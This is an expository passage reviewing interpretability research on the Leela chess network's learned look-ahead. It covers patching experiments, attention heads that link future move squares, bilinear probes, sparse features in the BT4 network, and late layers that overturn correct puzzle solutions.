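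The conference version of Jenner and colleagues' paper adds that the results also hold for Leela's value output, which estimates the chances of winning, drawing and losing. The value and move outputs use the same 15 layers, so this is not independent confirmation. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* repeated the patching on 8,648 puzzles that Leela gets wrong and found the same sequence of squares, with somewhat smaller effects.

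Effects also converge on a few squares in BT4, a newer Leela network studied with a different method. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) split the computation in each layer into thousands of sparse features. They removed active features one by one and recorded how much the probability of the chosen move changed. Over 1,000 random positions, the share of the total effect that came from features on the move's starting and landing squares rose with depth and came close to 100% in layer 14, the last of 15 counted from 0. Like the late rise at g6, the high share in the last layer follows from the design of the output head, but the gradual rise before it shows that the information reaches the two squares over many layers. Lin and colleagues also recovered the look-ahead that Jenner's team had reported, but only in one case study.

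### The attention head that connects the two squares

If h4 matters in layer 10 and g6 matters at the end, attention heads must carry information from one to the other. Each head in Leela assigns a weight to each of the 64 × 64 = 4,096 ordered pairs of squares, and that weight sets how much information moves from one square to the other.

Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each of the network's 360 attention heads in turn. L12H12 had a much larger average effect than any other head. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest of its 4,096 attention weights is the one that carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's target square. The team describes the head as moving information "backward in time", from a later move to an earlier one, although this happens within a single pass through the network.

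To test this, they set that one weight to zero and left everything else unchanged. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log-odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5, enough to take a probability from 50% to 18%. That is a remarkably large effect for one of Leela's roughly 1.5 million attention weights. Setting the other 4,095 weights in L12H12 to zero together had a much smaller effect.

The result is strong evidence for a specific connection in some puzzles, but it doesn't explain most of the look-ahead effect. In the large majority of puzzles, removing the weight lowers the log-odds by less than 1.5, while patching the third move's target square lowers them by 1.88 on average. Other heads probably carry similar information. Lin and colleagues found this kind of duplication in BT4, where several features in different layers indicate that a bishop controls a square, and removing any one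 of them has little effect.

The head's position fits the patching results, since the third move's target is important around layers 10 and 11 and the first move's target dominates after layer 12. The layer numbering is uncertain, though. Jenner and colleagues describe L12H12 as the 12th head in the 12th layer, which implies that they count from 1. But the axes of their chart of all the heads start at 0, and *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, which builds on their code, numbers the layers from 0. If the original paper does too, L12H12 is in the 13th of 15 layers, and the figures for layer 10 belong to the 11th. All the Leela results would then shift by one layer, so the distances between them would stay the same.

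### Heads that follow the movement of pieces

A network that looks ahead to a rook on h4 also has to work out what the rook does there. Jenner and colleagues found attention heads that could help with this, whose attention weights resemble the legal moves of one kind of piece. A "knight head", for example, connects each square mainly to the squares a knight could reach from it. By inspecting example positions, they identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads, spread fairly evenly over the 15 layers.

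They then blocked information from leaving the third move's target square, but only in heads that match the piece making that move. For a rook move from d4 to h4, they set to zero every attention weight in the 29 rook heads that carries information from h4 to any square except d4. They kept the connection to d4 so that Leela could still represent the move itself and would lose only information about its consequences. They ran the test on lines longer than three moves, where the third move still has consequences to work out.

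In 60% of these puzzles, the log-odds of the top move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the same square in the heads for other pieces, or a random square in the matching heads, had little effect. The drop therefore depends on both the square and the kind of piece.

These controls rule out general disruption, but they don't show that the heads represent future moves. Rook heads presumably also compute facts about the current board, such as which squares a rook on d4 attacks and what lies beyond them. A stricter control would block a square that the same rook could reach in one move but that plays no part in the solution. The test also reveals little about individual layers, because it blocks heads throughout the network at once. Blocking the heads one layer at a time would show which layers compute the consequences of the third move.

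### The fifth and seventh moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the patching to longer lines on the same fine-tuned network. For three- and five-move lines, Cruz reused the puzzles from Jenner's team, although he reports stricter limits for Little Demon 2 than they do (5% instead of 10% for the player's move, and 70% instead of 50% for the reply). For seven-move lines, he collected another 2,200 puzzles with looser limits.

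He sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square, giving each new square the next number. The knight-and-rook combination is 112 because the knight and the capturing pawn both land on square 1 (g6) and the rook lands on square 2 (h4). A line in which all three moves land on different squares is 123.

Patching the fifth move's target square lowers the log-odds of the correct first move in most groups of five-move puzzles, but by very different amounts. Cruz found that the size of the effect mainly depends on the last three moves:

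| Last three target squares | What happens on the board | Example | Effect of patching the fifth move's target |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAC | The opponent captures the piece that just moved, and the player then moves elsewhere | 11223 | Strong |
| ABC | All three moves land on different squares | 11234 | Moderate |
| ACC | The opponent moves elsewhere, and the player captures that piece | 11233 | Weak |

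The same order holds for the third move in three-move puzzles, where the effect is largest for 112 and smallest for 122. It holds only loosely for the seventh move, where the effects are small and about equal for AAC and ABC lines. Cruz concludes that the seventh move is near the limit of Leela's look-ahead. A separate square for the opponent's second or fourth move has no significant direct effect in any group.

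L12H12 is similarly selective. In three-move puzzles of type 112, patching its output reduces the log-odds by 0.73 on average, the largest effect of any head in any three-move group. No single head has a strong effect in types 122 and 123. In longer lines, L12H12 can also connect the fifth move's square directly to the first move's, as in type 11223. L12H17, in the same layer, accounts for much of the effect in some of the groups where L12H12 has little. Cruz finds that L12H12 matters more in lines that end in checkmate and L12H17 in lines that do not. L13H3 has a similar but weaker role. These heads all lie in layers 12 and 13 of 15 in the paper's numbering, so information from the third and fifth moves reaches the first move's square at about the same depth.

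Cruz takes this as evidence that Leela has general mechanisms that respond to an arrangement of moves wherever it occurs in the line, rather than separate ones for the third, fifth and seventh moves. The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. He compared dozens of groups, some with little more than 50 puzzles, and appears to have derived the rule from the same results he uses to support it. He also lists cases that don't fit the rule. For example, in puzzles of type 12334, L12H12 should mainly carry information from the fifth move's square, but it carries information from the third move's square instead.

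### Two lines at once

Jenner and colleagues use the term "look-ahead" rather than "search" because the experiments so far follow a single line of play. Search requires comparing several lines, whereas a network with look-ahead alone could examine one promising line and fall back on a safe move if that line fails.

To look for a second line, Cruz selected puzzles in which Leela gives two first moves a probability of at least 30% each and the moves that follow at least 70%. The two first moves and the two third moves had to land on four different squares, and he excluded lines that end in checkmate. Of about 4 million Lichess puzzles, 609 met these conditions. For patching, he used altered boards that make both first moves worse.

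When Leela chooses between two lines, A and B, patching the square where B's first move lands makes it more likely to choose A, and vice versa. The same often happens when Cruz patches the square of B's third move. Leela therefore holds information about the later part of both lines in the same forward pass. L12H12 appears to connect each line's third move to that line's first move, with little exchange between the two lines.

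Whether Leela compares the lines is less clear. The probabilities of all moves must add up to 100%, so lowering one move's score raises the probability of the others. If Leela gives 50% to each of two moves, the log-odds of A are the score of A minus the score of B. Damaging line B then raises the log-odds of A even if the network evaluates the two lines separately and the output layer picks the higher score. The four groups that Cruz reports are also small, with 36 to 111 puzzles each.

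Lin and colleagues found that different moves depend on largely separate computation in BT4. For the two most probable moves in each position, they listed the 100 features with the greatest influence on each move, then divided the number of shared features by the number of distinct features across both lists. This overlap averaged 7%, or about 13 of the 100 features in each list. It was 14% when both moves began from the same square and 0.2% for features picked at random. Like Cruz's results, this fits a network that evaluates candidate moves in parallel.

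In an interview with Filan, Jenner describes a test that comes closer to showing that Leela compares lines. In a few puzzles with two ways to start a checkmate, the team disrupted one of the starting moves, and Leela's estimate of its winning chances stayed high. When they disrupted both, the estimate fell by more than the two separate effects combined. One would expect this if the estimate depends on the better of the two lines. The team never published the test because they had no way to find enough suitable puzzles.

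### Sacrifices and unusual positions

After filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move in 83% of the puzzles, compared with 47% before. Most of these puzzles involve sacrifices, in which the player gives up a piece to gain something larger. A weak network is more likely to miss sacrifices, so the filter favors them.

Jenner and colleagues report results for the two kinds of puzzle separately. When the first two moves land on different squares, most of the effects are weaker but have the same form. The exception is L12H12, where removing the single weight between the third and first moves' squares has less effect than removing the other 4,095 weights, the reverse of the main result. The team suggests that the head may have a different function in these puzzles. This agrees with Cruz's finding that L12H12 responds strongly to puzzles of type 112 and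 weakly to those of type 123, although the two results come largely from the same puzzles.

The average reduction of 1.88 therefore mostly reflects sacrifices, and would presumably be smaller in a set of puzzles with the original share of 47%. In a comment on the blog post, Jenner adds that the mechanisms are "much less prevalent in random states" and that much of Leela's strength comes from sound decisions in normal positions. The claim about random positions rests on informal observation, so there is no figure to compare with 1.88.

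### Look-ahead or learned patterns

A reader of the blog post by Jenner and colleagues objected that the results would look the same if Leela had only memorized tactical patterns that span several moves. In the example, it could have learned that a knight move to g6 tends to win when Black's king is on h8, g8 is covered and a rook can reach the h-file. With more training it could learn exceptions, such as a black knight on g2 that guards h4, or a black bishop on d2 that can return to h6 and block the check. Such a network's move would also depend on whether h4 is available to the rook, so patching h4 would disrupt its choice of move even though it never follows the moves one by one.

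The two kinds of network would behave differently in unfamiliar positions. If no training game contained a bishop that could block this checkmate, a network relying on patterns would play the knight move anyway. A network that works through the line could reach the position after the rook move and find the block, using what it has learned about bishops in general.

Jenner replied that there is a continuous range between narrow patterns and a general procedure. A pattern might apply only to these exact squares, or also to the mirror image of the position, to any rook checkmate on the same file, or to any checkmate that a piece can block. Each step makes it more like a general procedure. He placed Leela somewhere in the middle and argued that the best evidence against narrow patterns is that the same attention heads are involved in a wide range of positions. The reader answered that a general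 pattern is still a pattern, because what matters is whether the network works out the resulting position.

Cruz's results give some support both to the view that Leela is planning and to the view that it is matching sophisticated patterns. L12H12 responds to the same arrangement of moves at different points in a line, which is difficult to explain with a separate memorized pattern for every tactic. But a general procedure for following moves should not depend so heavily on whether two of them land on the same square or whether the line ends in checkmate. Cruz concedes that his experiments can't determine which view is right.

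Patching is poorly suited to settling this, because it shows which squares hold information that Leela needs but not how the network computed it. The reader proposed instead training a network both to choose moves and to predict forced checkmates, with one type of tactic removed from the checkmate examples only. The network would still learn to play the tactic. If it could follow its own moves forward, it should also predict the checkmates they lead to, while a network that depends on patterns should not. Jenner expects a network to pass this test easily if the tactic is narrow and both predictions rely on the same layers, but is much less sure about a broad tactic, such as every back-rank checkmate.

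## Layers where future moves can be read out of Leela

Patching shows that Leela depends on information stored at the third move's target square, but not what that information is. To test whether Leela's activations identify the third move itself, Jenner and colleagues trained probes to predict it. The probes are most accurate after layer 12 of 15, about two layers later than the layer where patching the square has the most effect. Cruz later found that probes can also predict the opponent's replies, even though patching the squares where those replies land has no distinct effect.

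### A probe that compares two squares

Jenner and colleagues modeled their probe on L12H12, the attention head that connects the third move's target square to the first move's. An attention head computes how strongly to link two squares partly by comparing their vectors, and the probe does the same. They trained new weights for the probe because the head was never optimized to predict moves.

In the knight-and-rook puzzle, the first move lands on g6, and the probe has to find out that the third goes from d4 to h4. It looks for the target square first. For every square y on the board, it calculates

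P(third move lands on y) = softmax over y of [(U · h(y)) · (V · h(g6)) + c].

Here h(y) is the 768-entry residual stream vector at square y. U and V are learned matrices that each reduce a vector to 32 entries, and c is a learned constant. A second probe of the same form, with its own weights, then compares every square with the predicted target to find the square the piece moves from.

An invented example with two entries instead of 32 shows the calculation. Suppose V turns the vector at g6 into (2, 1), while U turns the vectors at h4, d7 and a1 into (2, 1), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Multiplying matching entries and adding the products gives scores of 5 for h4, 1 for d7 and −2 for a1. If these were the only squares, softmax would give h4 a probability of 98%.

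The probe is bilinear because its score is linear in each of the two vectors when the other is held fixed. Each probe has about 49,000 weights (2 × 32 × 768). Jenner and colleagues trained one for each layer on 70% of their 22,500 puzzles and tested it on the rest. Reducing the vectors to a number of entries other than 32 made little difference.

The probe takes the first move from Leela's final output, even when it reads an early layer. If it predicted correctly after layer 5, the activations there would therefore be consistent with "if the knight goes to g6, the rook goes to h4", but Leela might not have chosen either move yet.

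### Accuracy by layer

Probe accuracy for the target square rises through most of the network and peaks at 92% after layer 12. On a copy of Leela with random weights, the best probes reach only 15%. That is still far above the 1.6% expected from guessing among 64 squares, probably because an untrained network's activations contain information about the pieces and the location of each square. From this, a probe can learn which pairs of squares often occur together in puzzles.

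Jenner and colleagues also report 92% accuracy for predicting the whole third move, but their layer-by-layer curve covers only its target square. Predicting the whole move also requires getting the starting square right, so it can't be more accurate than predicting the target square alone.

The figure also depends on the puzzle filter, which kept only puzzles with nearly forced replies and so made the third move predictable. As with patching, the results are weaker when the first two moves land on different squares.

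In a replication, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* reports that probes predict the third move of the winning line with up to 90% accuracy on 23,601 puzzles that Leela solves, and up to 79% on the 8,648 it gets wrong. Probes can therefore read the third move from Leela even when it doesn't play the first. Some of the difference in accuracy may come from the puzzles themselves, because probes on an untrained network also do worse on the second set.

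The comparison with random weights shows that the probe can't predict the third move from the raw board, but not that Leela represents the move as a future event. Leela could have learned to mark every square from which a rook could give check, and the probe could then pick the one that best fits a knight on g6. A stricter test would use positions where the rook could check from two squares but only one belongs to the winning line.

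### Why the two curves peak at different layers

Patching the third move's target square has a large effect around layers 10 and 11. The probe for the third move is most accurate after layer 12, but by then that square has lost much of its influence and the first move's target square has the largest effect.

This resembles the board results in the transcript models, where edits weakened in late layers while the board stayed readable.

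The evidence for a gap is weaker in Leela, however, because the probe reads two squares and the patch changes only one. If L12H12 copies information about the rook's check from h4 to g6, the vectors at the two squares will then have something in common. A bilinear probe detects this, so its accuracy rises. Patching h4 after that has little effect, because g6 has its own copy. A single transfer would therefore explain both the rise in probe accuracy and the fall in the effect of patching h4.

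On this account, Leela may still be using the information about the third move at layer 12 on the g6 square, where patching has a large effect. The board experiments are easier to interpret because Karvonen, and Davis and colleagues, edited the same directions that their probes read.

The two tests may also measure different things. A patch at h4 replaces whatever differs there between the two boards, such as whether a piece on h6 would block the rook's check, while the probe only has to identify the square where the third move lands. Leela could represent that square in one layer and whether the move works in another.

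A fairer comparison would use a probe that reads one square and predicts whether the third move lands on it. If that probe were also most accurate in layers after the patching effect had declined, the gap would be much more like the one for the board.

### More distant moves

Cruz trained probes for the first to seventh moves. He charts their accuracies without listing the numbers, so the results are more useful for comparing moves than for precise estimates. In puzzles of type 1123456, where the opponent captures the first piece and every later move lands on a new square, accuracy falls as the moves get further away. Probes predict the seventh move's target only slightly better from Leela than from an untrained network, which agrees with the patching results for that move.

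In puzzles of type 12345, where all five moves land on different squares, the probes generally peak at layer 13. This is one layer later than Jenner and colleagues found, but Cruz used a subset of their puzzles, and the peak could easily shift by one layer if the curve is flat. In one place he describes the probes as reading the residual stream, and in another as reading activations from attention heads.

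Accuracy drops sharply at the last layer. Cruz suggests this is because Leela's two outputs, the move probabilities and the estimate of winning chances, rely on the next move and depend little on later ones. In Chess-GPT, by contrast, the board remains almost fully readable at the last layer.

Leela's design may make the drop steeper. Every square's final vector helps set the scores of the moves that start or land there, so anything else stored in it could interfere with those scores. Leela's rescaling also means that a large update in the last layer shrinks whatever was in the residual stream before. The drop means that the information is either gone or has changed into a form the probe can't read. A loss of influence alone can't explain it, though it could explain the fall at h4 in the patching experiments.

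### The opponent's replies

The clearest mismatch between what probes can read and what Leela uses concerns the opponent's moves. In puzzles of type 12345, probes find the target squares of the second and fourth moves with high accuracy, but patching a separate square for either move has no distinct direct effect in any of the groups Cruz studied. Because patching produces no peak for these moves, the mismatch doesn't depend on comparing where two curves peak.

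One explanation is that the patch leaves the information about the reply unchanged. In the knight-and-rook puzzle, Black's pawn captures on g6 whether or not there is a piece on h6. If Leela represents that capture the same way on both boards, swapping activations between them can't remove the information. The altered boards are designed to spoil the player's winning line, and many may leave the opponent's best reply unchanged.

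The test also checks whether the score of the correct first move falls, but hiding the opponent's best reply shouldn't lower that score. A better test would start with a tempting move that only one reply refutes, then remove the information about that reply. If Leela uses that information, the tempting move should become more likely.

The replies may also be readable without being important. Since even Little Demon 2 finds the second move in the filtered puzzles, ordinary facts about attacked and defended pieces may be enough to predict it. In line with this, Cruz's probes on an untrained network do notably better for the first and second moves than for later ones. He attributes this to common patterns in chess openings, but the current position also restricts the first two moves much more than later ones.

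The filter may also explain why the fourth move is harder to predict than the fifth. Jenner and colleagues selected for an obvious second move, but the fourth may not be forced. When the opponent has several equally good replies, the network has no single fourth move to represent, while the player's fifth move may be the same against all of them.

Finally, Leela may store the replies at several squares or pass them on indirectly, as Cruz suggests. The replies do not seem to be an intermediate step in the pathway through L12H12. In puzzles where the first two moves land on different squares, Jenner and colleagues cut the head's connection from the third move's target square to the second's. This had even less effect than cutting the connection to the first move's square. The results therefore show that Leela holds information about the replies, but not that it leaves this information unused.

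### Sparse features in a newer network

With probes, a researcher has to decide in advance what to look for. In their work on the newer network BT4, Lin and colleagues instead extracted sparse features first and interpreted them afterwards. They did this by training replacement layers, which imitate part of a network while using only a few features at a time. For the feed-forward step in each layer, which works on one square at a time, the replacement calculates

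z = the 30 largest entries of (E · x + b), with all others set to zero

ŷ = D · z + b′,

where x is the input to the step, ŷ approximates its output, and E, D, b and b′ are learned. There are 16,384 possible features in each layer, of which 30 are active at any square. The replacements for the attention steps work similarly, except that each feature first gathers a single number from other squares.

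All the replacements explain more than 60% of the variance in the outputs they imitate. The replacements for attention do worst in the middle layers, which Lin and colleagues attribute to more complex transfers of information there. Pathways traced through these layers may therefore be incomplete. The interventions run on the original network, so their effects on its moves are real even where the description of the computation is incomplete.

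In the main example, White can checkmate at once by capturing the pawn on h7 with the queen. BT4 gives this move a probability of 28.8%, lower than the 35.8% it gives a pawn capture on g7. One feature in the first layer marks squares that an enemy rook defends along its row. It is active at g7 but not at h7. When Lin and colleagues copied its activity to h7, as if the rook defended that square too, the probability of the checkmate fell to 9.3%.

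They also tracked how the copied feature affected later layers, which they count from 0. At h7, three features in layer 1 and one in layer 8 switched off completely. Two features in layer 13, which mark squares where a piece could give check or checkmate, lost only 15% and 31% of their activity. The later layers probably receive some of the same information by other routes.

In a second intervention, which is close to a board edit, Lin and colleagues removed a first-layer feature that detects White's pawn on g2. The probability of checkmate rose to 90.6%, close to the 91.7% that BT4 gives when the pawn is actually missing. Deleting a piece this early makes Chess-GPT play worse, but BT4 receives the board as input, so its first layer already represents the pawn. The result comes from only one position, but it fits the idea that an edit works once the network represents the fact being edited.

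The features that Lin and colleagues describe also change with depth. Some in layer 0 detect particular kinds of piece, and features in layers 1 to 8 track where pieces can move. One feature in layer 14 marks the target square of the move that BT4 is about to choose. Of the squares where this feature is active, 99.2% are such targets, and it is active on 78.7% of all such targets. Lin and colleagues describe only a selection of features, so their examples don't show how common each kind is in each layer.

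The evidence for look-ahead comes from individual cases. In the knight-and-rook combination, features for the rook's attack are active at h4, and attention features carry the information to g6. One of these attention features is in layer 14, the last of the 15. In another position, a feature in layer 13 marks that a knight could defend h7, and one in layer 14 carries this information back to the square the knight should move to. BT4 may therefore use information from future squares up to its last layer, later than L12H12 does in the older network.

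Researchers could also use sparse features to make the missing comparison between how well a future move can be read from a layer and how much Leela uses it there, because they can read and remove a feature at the same square and in the same direction. Over thousands of puzzles, they would record how active the features for the third move are in each layer and how much the first move changes when those features are removed. Lin and colleagues have not reported such a test.

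### Writing a future move into a network

If Leela uses the future move that a probe reads from its activations, adding that move to the activations should change what Leela plays now. No published experiment appears to have done this in a chess network. Lin and colleagues copied a fact about the current defenses, not a future move. Cruz made one of two lines more likely by damaging the other, without adding a new one.

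Researchers have read future moves out of a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network with three recurrent layers, each of which carries its state over to the next round of computation. For every square of the 8×8 grid, they trained linear probes to predict the direction from which the player will next enter it, or the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Either prediction could also be "never".

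Bush and colleagues then tried to make the network take a long route when a short one was available. They added the "never" vector to squares on the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful only if the network solved the puzzle by the long route. They tested 200 puzzles of each type and used random vectors of similar length for comparison.

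| Layer edited (of 3) | Player takes the long route | With random vectors | Box takes the long route | With random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The success rates of the random baseline vectors varied between sets, with a standard deviation of up to 38 percentage points. The probe vectors still did much better on average in every layer.

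In the Sokoban network, probes decoded the plan about equally well from all three layers, but edits to box routes worked best in the last one. Edits to Chess-GPT's last layer barely work. The difference is probably because the Sokoban network carries its edited state into further rounds of computation, so a change to its last layer can still affect later processing. Leela runs through its layers only once.

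*Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) describes a test that would be easier to adapt to chess. It concerns networks that build a route one stop at a time. The experimenters take the network's second choice for the next stop, work out which stops would follow, and strengthen the representations of those later stops:

r′ = r + α · W / ‖W‖²,

where r is the vector for a later stop and W is the probe's direction. This raises the probe's score by exactly α. They then measure whether the network's preference shifts towards its second choice, and compare the result with random directions and with stops at other points in the future.

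For Leela, the bilinear probe already supplies a possible direction. If f is the first move's target square, adding

β · Uᵀ · V · h(f)

to the vector at another square y raises the probe's score for y by β times the squared length of Uᵀ · V · h(f). Cruz's puzzles with two good lines would be a natural place to try this. An experimenter could strengthen the third move of the second-choice line before layer 10 and see whether its first move becomes more likely. Adding a vector of the same length at another square that the piece could reach would show whether the effect depends on the move itself. A failure would be harder to interpret, since the probe might read the third move accurately along a direction that Leela doesn't use.

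## Late layers that overturn a correct solution

On some puzzles, Leela's intermediate layers rank the winning move first, but its last layers replace it with a worse one. In *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) investigated whether Leela arrives at its move by gradual refinement. The latest revision, from November 2026 and titled *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, concentrates on these reversals. The tests for look-ahead give similar results whether or not Leela solves the puzzle, so information about a future move can be readable and have a causal effect without determining what Leela plays.

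### A logit lens for Leela

In most transformers, later layers add to the residual stream without rescaling it. The logit lens can therefore stop after any layer, normalize the stream once and pass it to the output head, as if all later layers had added zero. Leela's layers have an attention step and a feed-forward step, and each step ends by normalizing the stream itself:

h′ = LayerNorm(α · h + Attention(h))

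h″ = LayerNorm(α · h′ + FeedForward(h′)), with α ≈ 2.34

LayerNorm subtracts the average of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation and multiplies each entry by its own learned scale. If the activations skipped the later normalizations, they would reach the output head with their entries in the wrong proportions. Sandmann and colleagues therefore set the outputs of all later attention and feed-forward steps to zero but keep the normalizations. Each remaining step becomes

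h → γ ⊙ (h − mean) / standard deviation,

where γ is the list of learned scales and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The constant α drops out because it stretches the vector and its standard deviation equally.

The learned scales matter because they can change the relative sizes of a vector's entries. For example, the invented vector (3, 1, −1, −3) has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2.24, so dividing by the standard deviation gives (1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34). If the second entry has a learned scale of 2 and the others have 1, the second becomes 0.89. The first entry was three times as large as the second and is now 1.5 times as large. A readout after layer 10 goes through eight such steps.

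LayerNorm also adds learned constants, which the team leaves out for the later layers. Keeping them changes the share of puzzles solved at any layer by at most 2.7 percentage points. The team did not train a separate decoder for each layer because such decoders learn to reproduce the final output, and so would tend to hide the disagreements between layers that the team wanted to study.

### Playing strength by layer

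The readouts played a tournament against one another and the full network, always choosing their top move. Each pair played 400 games from 200 openings. Layer numbering starts at 0, so layer 13 is the fourteenth of 15.

| Move read after | Elo rating in the tournament |
|---|---|
| Input | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
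| Layer 14 (full network) | 2268 |

Layers 6 to 10 together add only 89 Elo points, while the last three layers add 1,151. By the standard Elo formula, the layer 13 readout would score about 3% against the full network. Bots that play the readouts on Lichess show the same pattern, with rapid ratings of 1008 after layer 10, 1637 after layer 13 and 2237 for the full network.

Patching the third move's target square at layer 10 already has a large effect on whether Leela finds a difficult move, but the moves decoded from that layer are those of a weak player. This is true even if Jenner and colleagues counted layers from 1, because their layer 10 would then be layer 9 here, where the decoded play is rated 1055.

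The two results are compatible because the output head scores a move using only the squares where it starts and lands. In the knight-and-rook puzzle, the information about the rook is on h4 in the middle layers, and the knight lands on g6. The lens switches off all later attention steps, so the information on h4 can't reach g6. The rating of 1082 therefore reflects only the information on each move's own squares, and layer 10 may hold much more.

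The rating rises slowly through the middle layers, then jumps at layer 12. In this numbering, that layer contains L12H12, the head that carries information from the third move's square to the first move's. This head could explain the jump, but the ratings come from whole games, and most positions in a game probably don't depend on it.

### Forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle "forgotten" if the correct first move ranks highest after some intermediate layer but not in the output. They filtered puzzles much as the original look-ahead study did, and also required Leela to give each of the player's later moves more than 50% probability when the game reaches it. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, which they compared with 23,601 solved ones.

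In the main example, Black can force checkmate in two by first capturing on f1 with the queen. Leela instead retreats the queen to c8, which Stockfish rates as losing by almost five pawns.

| Read after | Queen takes on f1 | Queen to c8 | Queen to d7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Layer 0 | 45.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Layer 10 | 59.3% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Layer 11 | 60.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
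| Layer 12 | 88.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Layer 13 | 30.6% | 2.4% | 7.4% |
| Output | 5.8% | 37.0% | 24.7% |

Some reversals are less severe. In another puzzle, a winning rook sacrifice falls from 88% after layer 10 to 12% in the output, but the two moves that overtake it lead to roughly even positions. In a third, the winning move finishes at 36.0%, just behind another move at 36.1%.

Most of the reversals happen in the last layer's feed-forward step. The correct move ranks first in 43.7% of the forgotten puzzles after layer 13. The last layer's attention step raises this share to 63.4%, and the feed-forward step that follows lowers it to zero, by definition. On ordinary positions too, the output of this feed-forward step is far larger than that of earlier ones, so the subsequent rescaling shrinks what was already in the stream.

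Removing the last layer would reduce the total number of forgotten and solved puzzles the network gets right. A readout after layer 13 gets 43.7% of the forgotten puzzles right but misses 23.3% of the solved ones. The last layer therefore loses about 3,800 solutions and gains about 5,500.

The forgetting also occurs in four other Leela networks, which have 10 or 15 layers and different widths. The causal tests that follow cover only one network. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) fine-tunes a larger Leela network and treats the interpretability results as true of deep square-token networks in general, but its network is wider than any the team tested for forgetting.

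### Look-ahead without the right move

Sandmann and colleagues tested whether a failure of look-ahead, the simplest explanation for these errors, was the cause by repeating the original study's three main analyses on the forgotten puzzles. As on solved puzzles, patching the third move's target square has a large effect and probes can decode the third move, though both results are somewhat weaker. Cutting the L12H12 connection from the third move's square to the first move's lowers the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, as in solved ones. In 61.6% of the forgotten puzzles, cutting it has a larger effect than cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together.

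The team attributes the smaller effects to the correct move's lower starting probability, which leaves its log-odds less room to fall. Log-odds have no lower limit in principle, but Leela's output seems to have a practical one. In the queen example, most bad moves end at about 0.2%. A move that starts at 50% can fall by 6.2 in log-odds before it reaches that level, while one that starts at 5.8% can fall by only 3.4.

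The queen example also shows that information can affect a move's score without changing which move Leela chooses. Cutting the L12H12 connection lowers the probability of the queen capture from 5.8% to 1.0%, so Leela uses information from the third move's square. But Leela retreats the queen with or without the connection. The information passes a log-odds test for causal use in both solved and forgotten puzzles, because the test measures one move's score and not which move scores highest. Karvonen's board edits passed a stricter test in this respect, since the edited network had to produce different moves.

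Leela's estimate of the player's winning chances also fails to reflect the solution. It averages 21.6% on forgotten puzzles, compared with 63.0% on solved ones. After the correct move is played, the average on forgotten puzzles rises to 75.6%, and the estimate in the queen example rises from 1.4% to 99.8%. Leela therefore rates most of these positions as wins one move later, but the look-ahead information in the original position is not enough to correct either its move choice or its estimate.

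### Luck, rules of thumb or look-ahead

Some of the correct moves in intermediate layers could come from luck rather than look-ahead. Each puzzle has 15 intermediate readouts, counting the input, and one correct answer among them is enough for the puzzle to count as "forgotten". If each readout had an independent 5% chance of being right, 54% of puzzles would have at least one correct readout (1 − 0.95¹⁵). The real figure would be lower because neighboring layers tend to agree.

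Others could come from simple rules. In the queen example, the winning move already ranks first after layer 0, where four queen captures share 98% of the probability. A rule such as "capture something with the queen" would explain this. The winning move's rise from 60% to 88% at layer 12 is better evidence of look-ahead, since the main alternative, another queen capture with check, falls from 23% to 3% there.

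To answer the objection, Sandmann and colleagues first check whether look-ahead is present. They count it as present when patching the third move's square has a larger effect than 95% of patches at random squares. This is true of 85.9% of the 5,597 forgotten puzzles suitable for patching, compared with about 5% expected by chance.

They then tested whether the intermediate solution depends on the L12H12 connection. They took the 2,068 puzzles with look-ahead where the correct move still ranks first after layer 13, cut the connection, and read the move at that layer again.

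| Connections cut | Correct move no longer on top after layer 13 |
|---|---|
| Third move's square to first move's square, in L12H12 | 29.9% |
| All other 4,095 connections in L12H12 | 9.8% |
| The strongest other connection in L12H12 | 5.8% |
| Third move's square to first move's square, in L12H12 and L13H3 | 44.4% |
| The strongest other connection in each of the two heads | 7.5% |

This test is stricter because it records whether the top move changes. It shows that many of the intermediate solutions depend on look-ahead. The correct move often leads only narrowly at this layer, with a median probability of 39%, so a slight disturbance can displace it. The controls account for this. The team regards the percentages as lower bounds because the information can also travel by other routes.

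In the remaining puzzles, the network may have found the correct move by luck or simple rules. In more than half of this group, the correct move stays in first place when both connections are cut, and the test doesn't show whether other look-ahead pathways or simpler rules keep it there. The group also excludes the 56% of forgotten puzzles in which the correct move has already lost first place by layer 13. These include the solutions that appear only briefly in an early layer, which are the most likely to be accidental.

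### The shift towards safe play

In 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution begins with a capture, a check or a sacrifice. In 68.3%, Leela plays a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favor safety in general, so they measured how the moves preferred by each layer would change the position:

preference of a layer = Σ (probability of the move at that layer × change in the concept after the move).

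The concepts are terms from Stockfish 8's evaluation function, such as the safety of the player's own king. Suppose a check increases the player's threats by 60 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) and a retreat leaves them unchanged. A layer that gives the check a 70% probability and the retreat 30% has a preference of 42 centipawns for threats. If a later layer gives the check only 20%, its preference is 12 centipawns.

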